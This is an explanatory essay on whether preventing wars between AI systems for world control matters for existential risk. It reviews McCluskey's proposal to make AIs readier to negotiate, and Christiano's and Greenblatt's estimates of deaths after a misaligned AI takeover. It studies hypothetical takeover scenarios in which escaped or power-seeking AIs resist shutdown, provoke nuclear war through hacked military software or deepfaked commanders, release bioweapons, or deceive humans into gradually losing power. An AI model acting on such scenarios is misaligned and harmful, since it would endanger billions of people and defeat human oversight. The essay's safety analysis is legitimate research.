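# Preventing destructive wars between AI systems for control of the world: is it a priority for reducing existential risk?

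## When AI systems might fight each other for control

A war between AI systems for control of the world is a hypothetical conflict in which several AI systems of similar strength use force against one another, and the winner, or the winner's owners, ends up with power over everyone else. It is studied as an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Much of the writing on existential risk instead considers a single AI system that pulls so far ahead that nobody can oppose it. A war between AI systems might kill billions of people, so the practical question is whether anyone should work now to make it less likely. Peter McCluskey, who in April 2025 proposed making AI systems more willing to negotiate with each other, thinks that even a tiny reduction in the risk would be worth a lot.

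### Some terms

In an AI takeover, AI systems act against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power from humans. An AI is misaligned if its aims differ seriously from what its developers intended. It is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains the term this way in his essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* and on the podcast AXRP (2021). Because the definition concerns what an AI tries to do, an intent-aligned AI may still misjudge which action is right, as a well-meaning human assistant may.

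The definition doesn't specify who "you" are. Two AIs that faithfully serve opposing generals are both intent-aligned, so alignment in this sense doesn't rule out war between them.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to take control of the world whatever rivals do. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the agent's situation, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may also need to be safe from later attacks. An AI system might therefore be able to destroy the world well before it could control it.

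In a multipolar world, several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Arnold and Dakara use "multipolar" a little more broadly, to describe any future in which no single AI or agent takes over.

Expected deaths let us compare dangers that differ in both size and likelihood. They are the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. In an invented example, a 1 percent chance of a war that kills 1 billion people contributes 10 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 percent chance of a war that kills all 8 billion contributes another 8 million. Cutting the chance of the deadlier war from 0.1 to 0.09 percent would avert 800,000 expected deaths, so a very small change in probability can look very valuable.

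### Why the middle period is the dangerous one

It helps to divide the future into three periods, according to what the strongest AI system could do.

- In the early period, no AI system could win control of the world by force.
- In the middle period, a leading AI might win control by force but cannot count on it, because rivals are close behind.
- In the late period, one AI system has a decisive advantage and can win easily.

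An AI system that tried to take over the world in the early period would fail and expose itself by trying. In the late period, its rivals would have little reason to start a fight they would lose. A takeover then might still kill many people, but it would be a conquest of humans rather than a war between AIs.

In the middle period, a leading AI system has a real chance of winning a war, but waiting reduces that chance. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning today but expects only a 50% chance next year because a rival is catching up. If it expects to fight eventually, it has a reason to attack now. Both sides might prefer a settlement, but rational rivals can still fight when neither trusts the other to keep a deal after the balance of power shifts.

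The closest real evidence comes from states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They give several reasons to doubt that governments would do the same over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Policymakers may dismiss the prospect as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's AI program. And the United States and China, the two leading countries, both have nuclear weapons, so a strike on data centers could bring nuclear retaliation. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems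 build better AI systems at increasing speed.

These doubts apply only partly to AI systems. A capable AI would be unlikely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The threat of retaliation would restrain it only to the extent that it cared about or depended on what the missiles would destroy. Eliminating a rival's program would still be difficult.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two Cold War examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so the examples show only that fear of a rising rival leads people to consider a first strike, not that it leads them to launch one.

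Misjudgment could make war somewhat more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that one can count planes and missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure and existing tests of it are imprecise. Two sides might therefore each go to war believing that they had a good chance of winning. Uncertainty about the other side's intentions, however, can help keep the peace by leaving room for a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over its adversaries, argues that reassurance is hard if adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain such an advantage and abuse it. If they worry about this but are quite unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking first.

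No one knows how long the middle period would last. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a world in which the relative power of nations is shifting dramatically cannot last long, and must settle into rule by one power, a stable multipolar order or catastrophe. The late period might never arrive. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military capability extremely rapidly and undermined other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually through the economy, as industrial technology did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage. A leading AI that understood this might never think the gamble worth taking.

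### An early version of the idea

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sorted several dozen disaster scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. They estimated that the probability and seriousness of AI failures would peak after the first self-improving AI appears and before an AI or group of AIs reaches global power.

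That stretch of time overlaps with the middle period, but the sentence covers AI failures of every kind, not wars in particular. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of their scenarios to future work. They do list the "late-stage risks of AI wars and AI halting" (an AI halts when it stops working) among the risks that researchers have underexplored. The word "late-stage" is a little confusing, since in their fuller account the AIs fight until one of them, or a small group, wins, which puts the fighting before anyone has global power.

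They also explain why the risk of war between AIs has been neglected. Most people in AI safety, they write, assumed that the first AI to improve itself would quickly surpass all others, so that only one would matter. Others expected several AIs to be so good at negotiating that they would merge into one. People who held either assumption had little reason to consider war between AIs.

Their case against a lone winner rests on a rough calculation. Suppose about 100 teams are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and all succeed within two years of each other, at evenly spaced times. The gap between successes is then 730 days divided by 100, or about a week. Self-improvement requires testing each new version, so a week may be too short to gain a decisive advantage, and several AIs would be growing in power at once. The result depends heavily on the number of teams, which is a guess.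 With only the ten or so main players that Turchin and Denkenberger count, the gap would be about 73 days.

They then describe what an AI in this position might do. It is only slightly more capable than humans and short of time, because its owners may switch it off and other AIs may overtake it. If it has escaped, its owners could run a second copy to hunt it down, which would be one route to an AI war. With little time to find an elegant plan, it would use crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a fairly simple bioweapon. They suggest that a more advanced system that could build its own nanomachines could probably take over without killing anyone. If that is right, the weaker system is more destructive, which is a further reason to worry about the middle period. No experiment supports any of this, and it all depends on the assumption that an AI in such a position would want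 to seize control.

### Three kinds of war

The phrase "war between AIs" covers three rather different situations, and a measure that helps in one of them may be useless in another.

In a war between misaligned AIs, neither side is fighting for anything humans want. People die as bystanders, or because one side finds it convenient to kill them. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AIs might fight by cyberattack, economic attrition or open violence, and might switch between these. Open violence would be the worst for humans because its side effects could reach the whole Earth, as fallout and nuclear winter would after a nuclear war between superpowers. Better alignment would prevent this kind of war because there would be no misaligned AIs to fight it.

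AIs that serve rival states or companies might fight even if all of them were perfectly intent-aligned, because their owners wanted to win. Such a war would resemble earlier wars between great powers, but with new weapons and less time to make decisions. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine AI systems merging with governments and inheriting their borders and values. Rendall and colleagues add a more immediate worry about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between China and the United States. For preventing this kind of war, treaties and restraint between the owners matter at least as much as the character of the AIs.

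In the last kind of conflict, a mostly aligned AI attacks a later system from another developer before it grows strong, fearing that it won't share human aims. McCluskey's proposal is mainly about this case. Such a war could endanger humans even if the leading AI means well. Turchin and Denkenberger note that an indifferent AI could use a friendly AI's concern for people to blackmail it, by threatening to release a virus that would kill everybody. Even two benevolent AIs might fight over what is good, for instance if one cared only about humans and the other about all living things. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

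A war between humanity and a single AI is a separate problem, as is an ordinary war in which armies use AI as a tool.

### How close the rivals are

A middle period requires close rivals, and on public tests the leading developers are close. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic were tied in November 2026 at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what AI models can do. On a different index, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic had overtaken Google. Leads are also short. Epoch AI, which produces the capabilities index, found that GPT-4 led it for roughly a year from March 2023 and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching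 Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as Anthropic's.

Public scores leave out whatever the companies have not released, and Parekh reports that OpenAI has an internal model that is better at predicting text than anything it sells. Similar test scores also don't imply similar military power. The world still appears to be in the early period. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Taking control of the world is presumably harder than office work. But if AI systems become strong enough to try for control while the leading systems are as closely matched as they are now, they will have rivals.

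Conflict-specific work aims to make war between AIs less likely, as distinct from work on alignment in general. Whether anyone should do it depends on how many deaths it could avert and what else the same people and money could accomplish.

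## The 2025 proposal to make AIs readier to negotiate with each other

McCluskey made his proposal in a short blog post, *Should AIs be Encouraged to Cooperate?* (2025), prompted by *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a story on the forum LessWrong. In McCluskey's summary of the story, the first AI powerful enough to attempt world conquest sees that other AIs, imperfectly aligned with it, will soon become dangerous. It concludes that it needs to take a few violent and decisive steps now instead of relying on persuasion and negotiation, and most humans die.

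McCluskey finds the story fairly unrealistic, but close enough to reality that he wants to analyze similar scenarios. He asks whether developers could get the first AI in that position to negotiate with its rivals instead of destroying them. He says much of the writing on cooperation between AIs treats them as generic rational agents that respond to influences as humans do. He is more interested in the dispositions of the first very powerful AIs, because developers can shape those.

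### What the proposal assumes

McCluskey assumes that the leading AI has at most a weakly decisive advantage, which places the scenario in the middle period. The leading AI could lose a war, so it has a reason to negotiate. It would have little to gain from a deal if its lead were overwhelming, and it could wait until victory was easy if it expected its lead to grow.

McCluskey admits that this conflicts with some models in which AI improves very fast, and with models in which one company has a unique insight that others find hard to copy, but he thinks it fits an extrapolation of current trends. In an earlier post, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he considered why people disagree about this. Some think human reasoning has many flaws that would be simple to leave out of an AI, giving whoever did so first a big advantage. He finds this partly misleading, because many of the supposed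 flaws are biases that serve the people who have them. Others think AIs will surpass humans only in narrow domains for the foreseeable future, in which case a modest alliance of AIs could probably defeat any one of them. He finds neither extreme very plausible.

He also assumes that when the AI becomes dangerous it is mostly aligned with human interests, and would use violence only to defend its goals against other AIs. It might not stay aligned if it reflected on its values for long enough, but it can't predict that far ahead.

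Negotiation's usefulness to humans depends on this assumption. If the AI would fight only because it fears what a rival will do to its goals, a deal that protects those goals removes its reason to fight. Because the goals include human welfare, the deal would probably protect people too. Without the assumption, two AIs could make peace with each other and still kill us. One reader of McCluskey's post thought the original story was really about an AI whose values diverge deeply from ours, which no longer needs humans to run its economy and finds it cheaper to take their property than to trade with them. More cooperation between AIs wouldn't have saved the humans in that story.

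But an AI that cares about people also has a strong reason not to start a war that kills most of them, so the assumption makes the war less likely. McCluskey partly recognizes this. He writes that the AI would have little evidence about whether the next AI would be better or worse aligned than itself, so the parts of it that care about human wellbeing wouldn't see a large advantage in a pivotal act, meaning a drastic step that settles who controls the future. He therefore wants to make an already hesitant AI hesitate a bit more.

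McCluskey also expects the AI to have a messy mix of goals rather than a coherent utility function. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent with a coherent one acts to make the expected number as high as possible. The messy mix would include goals picked up in pretraining, when the AI learned to predict huge amounts of text, and general values from training to be helpful, harmless and honest. With goals like these, an extra push toward compromise could tip the decision. An AI with a fixed utility function would compare the expected results of war and of a deal, and a habit of compromising would matter only if the function gave it weight.

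But coherent AIs might find peace easier in another way. In his 2022 post, McCluskey described an ideal deal in which AIs read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared utility function that gives each as much control over the future as it can expect. He doubted it would go quite like this, because an explicit utility function probably won't fully describe an AI's values, and one AI may deceive another about what code it is running.

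Today's models fit the assumption fairly well. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements describing outcomes and had an AI model write better and worse versions of each. They then asked various models to choose between each version and 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an option should never make the model choose it less often. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of cases with reasoning turned off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so a bigger model isn't necessarily more coherent. The test is strict, since one small drop in how often a model chooses an improved option counts as a failure.

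Models' preferences look more consistent in easier tests. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single ranking to some of the choices. The ranking predicted about 94% of the other choices. This test was easier because those choices were among the same outcomes, whereas Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes to see whether the preferences carried over.

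By the time an AI could try to conquer the world, it may be much more coherent than McCluskey expects. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train for consistency directly, for instance by training a model to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes.

Finally, McCluskey expects the AI to be uncertain and risk-averse enough to wonder whether it should compromise rather than gamble on winning. An invented example shows how much risk aversion could matter. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning everything, its only rival has the other 40%, and the war destroys nothing that either wants. If each AI values twice the resources exactly twice as much, the leader won't accept less than 60% of the world and the rival won't accept less than 40%, so they have nothing to gain from a deal. If the value of resources to each AI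 instead rises only with their square root, the leader would accept 36% and the rival 16%, which leaves 48% of the world to bargain over. A real war would be destructive, so even AIs with no risk aversion would have some room for a deal, but less than risk-averse AIs would.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, make a similar argument about deals between AIs and humans. Humans would have to offer a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. The strongly risk-averse AI in their example would accept about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would pay.

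That 51% matters because no offer would be enough if the AI thought it was less likely to be paid than to win, so the scheme fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. The same should hold between AIs. If a broken deal would be as bad for the leader as a lost war, a leader with a 60% chance of winning needs to be more than 60% confident that its rival will keep the deal, and risk aversion does not provide that confidence.

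Risk aversion could even make war more likely. Waiting is risky when a rival is catching up, and a cautious AI that expects to be attacked eventually may decide that striking first is safer. So McCluskey's assumption favors peace only if the AI can get a deal it considers safer than fighting.

### What developers could change

McCluskey calls his ideas for influencing AIs half-baked, and hopes that others will build a complete package out of them.

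He would start with the training data. Some of it describes AIs that assume other AIs will be hostile and uncooperative, and he worries that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He would add examples of AIs merging their utility functions or setting up a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views bargain over what to do. Merging utility functions is an odd example for AIs that he expects to lack coherent utility functions. A parliament seems more suitable, since it can represent a mixture of goals without first putting them on a single scale. There is already some evidence that such text affects behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cut misaligned choices in small models from 45% to 9% by adding documents about well-behaved AIs.

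McCluskey would also point the AI to evidence that similar training data produces similar goals, so that it wouldn't expect to give up much in a compromise. This might help, but similar goals are not enough for peace. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that humans resemble each other even more closely in this respect and still often fail to cooperate.

Developers could also train AIs together with other AIs. McCluskey's simple example is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, a method in which each agent takes into account how its behavior changes what the other agent learns. Simple agents learned to cooperate this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. He also likes testing AIs in simulated worlds, and self-other overlap training, which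 makes a model represent itself and others more similarly. He wants the "others" to include fairly capable AIs. This kind of training might be somewhat expensive, but he thinks it would be valuable for other safety reasons too.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, could make an AI more averse to conflict and risk, and less sure that a hasty pivotal act would succeed. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instilled risk aversion by training models to act on a written description of their character, though the method worked much better on some models than on others. Training cannot include a real decision about conquering the world, and Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that developers can feasibly train risk aversion only on low-stakes gambles.

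McCluskey's last idea concerns decision theory, the rules by which an agent turns its beliefs and goals into choices. He'd like AIs to use a theory that allows "acausal" trade, in which two agents that can't communicate each do something for the other because each expects the other to reason the same way. An AI might then hold back from attacking because it expects a similar AI in its position to do the same. McCluskey admits he doesn't know how developers could make current AIs follow a particular decision theory.

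Nobody knows which AI will end up in the lead, so several of the leading developers would need to adopt these measures to make sure they reach it. The leading AI would also need reason to believe that its rivals had received similar training, because a willingness to negotiate is of little use if it expects them to break their promises. McCluskey thinks developers could easily make their AIs a bit more cooperative, but he doesn't explain how one company's AI could check how another company had trained its own.

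### How much McCluskey expects it to help

McCluskey sees less than a 5% chance that a leading AI will want to attempt the kind of conquest in the story within ten years (by April 2035). He doesn't say how he arrived at this estimate. It covers only whether an AI will want to attempt conquest, so the chance of a war that kills billions in that period must be lower. The estimate doesn't cover the years after 2035.

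He began writing in the hope that his idea would noticeably lower his overall estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but he concluded that it makes a big difference only in situations he considers unlikely. He thinks the leading AI will most likely decide that it can't win a war, and then it won't start one even if it dislikes compromise. A second possibility, which he thinks may be less likely, is that the AI will see a clear need for war and believe it can win, and then a slight preference for negotiation won't stop it. His measures matter between these two cases, when the AI might win but isn't sure that it should try.

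He still thinks the work is worth doing. His closing argument is roughly this:

1. A leading AI might find itself in this middle situation.
2. If it chose to fight, the war could kill all 8 billion people.
3. Developers can reasonably do at least a little to make it choose negotiation instead.
4. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of 8 billion deaths is worth a lot.

Therefore developers should do what they reasonably can.

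It's hard to deny that a tiny reduction would be worth a lot, but the conclusion also requires that the work not increase some other danger by as much. McCluskey isn't sure this holds. He thinks humans are more likely to lose power gradually, through subtle deception by AIs, than through a war of conquest, and he worries that more cooperation among AIs might make the deception harder to catch. He leans toward thinking more cooperation is good, but wants a deeper analysis than his own.

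The argument also doesn't show that the work is a priority. The same reasoning would support any of the many projects that slightly reduce the chance of extinction. McCluskey presents the idea only as a way to reduce the risk slightly that takes fairly few resources, and adds that cooperation is valuable in general even if it turns out not to matter here.

### Will AIs cooperate anyway?

Some readers of the post thought that AIs would learn to cooperate without any special effort. They argued that a single running copy of a model can't survive alone, because companies run thousands of nearly identical copies to use their hardware efficiently, and keeping up with the frontier takes training runs that cost more than $100 million. Selection should therefore favor AIs that are more cooperative than humans. One reader added that by the time a single copy could survive alone, humans would no longer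 be useful to it, and the remaining problem would be alignment.

This is a good reason to expect copies of one model to work together, but McCluskey is worried about rivals. Close cooperation among a company's AI instances would make them stronger in a conflict but no more peaceful, just as cooperation among soldiers makes an army better at fighting other armies. Even copies may have different interests. Thornley and MacAskill leave open whether an instance would care at all about resources going to other instances of the same model, and recommend paying each one separately to be safe.

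AIs with different owners have less in common. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that if AI agents are even moderately aligned with their owners, we should expect them to both cooperate and compete, as people do, with a persistent risk of conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that alignment is not enough, and that safety researchers should put more effort into helping AIs reach outcomes that benefit everyone they serve. It adds that AIs can do less to reach such outcomes if the people they serve are badly at odds.

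Another reader gave a better example, because the AIs in it have different owners. A patient's AI may soon be booking appointments with a doctor's AI, and companies will want to train their AIs to negotiate long before any AI could conquer the world. AIs would get practice in making deals with strangers. But the same reader noted that the patient's AI could lie about how urgent the problem is to get an earlier appointment. A doctor's office can survive some lying and can refuse to deal with a patient whose AI keeps doing it, but an AI that wrongly trusts a rival not to attack may never get a second chance.

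AIs might eventually have better ways to check each other's intentions than humans do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* questions whether reading source code would be one of them, comparing it to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. In *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, McCluskey expected AIs to cooperate with each other more than with humans in the long run, partly because they could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words. But he thought AIs of roughly human intelligence were unlikely to cooperate closely enough to merge their goals, because evolution selected humans heavily for the ability to model one another and developers will probably put less emphasis on that skill. If he is right, AIs could become able to fight a war for control before they are good at avoiding one.

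## Estimates of how many people would die, and how many because AIs fight

Several people have estimated how many humans would die if misaligned AIs took over the world. None gives a separate figure for war between AIs, but they discuss the causes of death, and one puts numbers on each cause, so we can work out roughly how much war could contribute.

### Why a few days could matter

One of the main discussions began with *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about AI. Soares argued that an AI truly indifferent to humans would kill us all. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and if it enclosed the sun to collect all its light, the Earth would freeze.

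He also said that an AI with no rivals might kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might threaten it. One commenter replied that the AI could instead assign several superintelligent police to each human, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments that he thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance was closer to 50% than to 99%. His main argument was that an AI would gain very little by killing us, and he guessed the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Most of the gain would come from growing faster, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate, and keeping the planet livable might slow the AI down by about a month. People would gladly spend more than a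 trillionth of their income (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on many things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well. An AI that cared about us even that little could have enough reason to let us live.

War between AIs changes this calculation. As a group, the AIs lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, because nearly all of the universe's resources will still be there afterwards. But an AI that gets a few days ahead of its rival may end up with a much larger share of those resources.

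Suppose two AIs are at war and each one's industry doubles every week. If one of them pauses for a week to move people into shelters, it will have half as many factories as its rival when it starts again, and it may lose the war. If both pause for a week, neither gains on the other and both lose very little. They would both agree to this if they could trust each other to keep the agreement. Without that trust, neither can safely pause, so they might kill people even though both would rather keep them alive.

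Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He listed three others:

- Weak AIs might kill many people while taking over. They might carry out threats to make humans back down, or find it hard to make sure that humans are harmless without killing them. Christiano regards this as basically the same problem, since here too the AI is fighting an opponent of similar strength.
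- AIs might want something that conflicts with our survival. For instance, they might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data center, or be too impatient to accept any delay.
- An AI might not care about us at all and kill us for the resources. This is the case Soares described, and Christiano thought it less likely than any of the others.

Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is easy, one AI will soon win and any conflict will be short. He also said he didn't think about this much.

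Soares expects the middle period to be brief or absent. If he's right, that leaves little time for a race in which each day of delay matters. But a short war can also kill many people, since missiles can cross the world in under an hour. His reply is therefore a good answer to the worry about a long industrial race but a weaker one to the worry about weapons.

Other people in the thread argued about whether the number of AIs matters. One said that Soares seemed to assume a single AI in charge of the world, which they found unlikely. Someone answered that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another commenter thought it plausible, but no more than 80% likely, that several groups would be competing, and expected the AIs to disempower humans together even while they fought each other. European colonial powers similarly conquered other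 peoples while constantly at war with one another. This commenter expected the AIs to reach a peaceful settlement eventually, but only after humans had lost.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, published a more detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in September 2025. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people now alive will die in expectation, and that there is about a 25% chance of human extinction. He imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, but counts extinction at any time in the following 300 years if the takeover caused it. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic is very speculative.

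He considers three causes of death. AIs might kill people as a byproduct of industrial expansion, to take over or stay in power, or because they actively want to.

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself (if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction) | no figure | 5% | 25% |
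| A wish to kill people | 8% | 4% | no figure |

Greenblatt derives only the figures for industrial expansion step by step. He thinks rapid expansion would kill everyone unless the AIs had some motivation to prevent it, and he gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small one. They might care about us a little, or others might offer them something to keep us alive, such as aliens they meet later or distant civilizations that engage in acausal trade. He then gives about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. So the chance that people are spared is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, or about 70%.

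Two adjustments make this a bit more hopeful. First, there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care about us a lot, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the chance of being spared to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%. Second, the AIs may not want to expand quickly. Together, these give the 25% chance in the table. Of the 30% of people who die in expectation, 15 percentage points come from extinction, about 7 from cases in which most but not all people die, and about 7 from cases in which a smaller share die.

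It is less obvious how Greenblatt gets from the table to his totals. If the causes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 78%. Extinction is then 22% likely, close to his rounded 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

He doesn't explain the 35%, but it roughly follows from the other numbers. Apart from extinction, industrial expansion accounts for 14 percentage points of deaths, spread over the 85% of cases in which it doesn't kill everyone, so it kills about 16% of people in those cases. The same calculation gives about 21% for the takeover itself. If these are independent, the share of people who die from one or the other is 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 = 34%. Adding a little for the AIs that want to kill us brings the total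 to 35%.

The arithmetic is fine, but the inputs are guesses that have changed considerably. In the thread under Soares's post, Greenblatt first put 50% on a takeover killing more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%, with about 40% on its killing more than half. Then, in a comment on his own notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people from 25% to about 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction from 15% to about 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

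He didn't recalculate the totals. If nothing else in the table changes, the new figures imply about a one in three chance of extinction and an expected death toll of between 55% and 60% of people.

### Would AIs care enough to spare anyone?

The largest disagreement about Greenblatt's numbers is over the 85%. One commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a planet you care about only slightly. If you like peaches much more than apples, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than a small part of it on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a tiny share of what it has even if it could do a great deal with that share. He thinks humans often care in this way. For example, most people wouldn't kill a planet of aliens for their resources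 if leaving the aliens alone meant giving up so small a share.

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's site put the chance that AIs would have any such motivation at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader thought that if developers could make an AI care about people in the right way, there probably wouldn't be a takeover.

How many deaths we should attribute to war depends heavily on whether the AIs would have killed us anyway. An AI that would wipe us out in any case can't kill more of us by fighting a war first, though it can kill us sooner. If the reader is right that at least 85% of takeovers end with nearly everyone dead whether or not the AIs fight, peace between them would save few people for long. War makes the most difference if Greenblatt and Christiano are right that many AIs would otherwise let us live, so optimism about what AIs would do in peacetime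 is a reason to worry more about war between them.

### How a war would kill bystanders

A war between AIs could kill many people even if no one targeted humans. Discussions of takeover describe several ways this could happen.

An uncoordinated industrial race is closest to Christiano's argument. Greenblatt gives it as one of three reasons why a small motivation to spare people might not be enough, along with impatient AIs and AIs that make mistakes or never get around to it. He adds that this reason applies only if an AI acting alone would have to give up a substantial fraction of its resources to keep people alive. This could be true if a delay lets its rivals take most of what it would have had, but not if it only has to give up the resources needed to build some shelters.

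Rivalry also removes a possible source of safety. A single AI with no interest in rapid growth might leave the Earth more or less as it is. But if several AIs have power and only some want to expand quickly, the expansion goes ahead unless the AIs agree to limit it or the others fight to stop it. A peace in which no AI interferes with the others could therefore be worse for us than a war. A deal between the AIs would help only if it limited what they did to the Earth.

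Some people would die in failed attempts to take over. Greenblatt argues that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from causing mass death, for instance by starting a pandemic. A commenter objected that the strength of the leading AI matters, not the number of AIs. On this view, almost any misaligned AI that humans could still threaten would benefit from killing most of them, because they could launch missiles, sabotage its equipment or build a competing AI.

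Greenblatt thought this was unclear. Killing many people early on might provoke a stronger response, and an AI might do better by building up power slowly. Human coups kill surprisingly few people, and he thinks the reasons partly apply to AI. Several people replied that coup leaders need a population to rule, whereas an AI doesn't. That seems right for an AI with enough robots to run its own factories and power plants. Until then, it needs human workers and allies, so it has some reason not to kill them.

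But one commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that rivals may leave an AI no time to build up power slowly. A respondent to *quick polls on agi doom* (EA Forum, 2025) adds that developers usually retire a model fairly soon, so a power-seeking model may try to take power even when its chances are poor. The respondent thinks such an AI would have to use violence, or at least threaten humanity with it.

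Like Turchin and Denkenberger, Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to be deadlier. His reason is that they would find it harder to be confident of succeeding without killing people. He adds that an AI that has won only partial control may exterminate people to protect that control.

Nuclear war is the most concrete case. The commenter who worried about rushed takeovers suggested that an AI could start one by breaking into military software or by imitating human commanders with deepfakes. Afterwards, it would only need enough working robots, power and factories to rebuild.

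Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity, and guessed less than 25% (about 2 billion people). He expected the explosions to kill fewer than a billion people and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill many more. The commenter mostly accepted this, and added that an AI with advanced technology might prevent some of the famine if it chose to. Greenblatt's guess is the closest thing in these discussions to a death toll for a war between AIs, but it covers only nuclear weapons, and an engineered pandemic might kill more people. He also gave no probability that AIs would start a nuclear war.

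### Would a war kill only some of us?

John Clark Levin, who respects Greenblatt's work but disagrees with this estimate, thinks that outcomes in the middle are unlikely. He expects that AI will either kill relatively few people or kill nearly everybody. His overall probabilities, which don't assume a takeover, are:

- a 29% chance that humanity dies out, or that AI keeps a tiny number of people alive in conditions like those of a zoo
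- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%.

Levin says that this comes to about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. He doesn't show the calculation, but we get his answer if we assume that half of humanity dies on average in the 8% of cases in the middle. Expected deaths are then 29 + 4 = 33 percentage points, and 33 divided by 37 is 89%. The 37 leaves out every case in which fewer than 1% of people die, even if AIs take over. If 10 points of Levin's remaining 63% were takeovers that killed almost no one, the figure would fall to 33 divided by 47, or 70%. Greenblatt does count such takeovers, so the gap between their estimates may be smaller than it looks.

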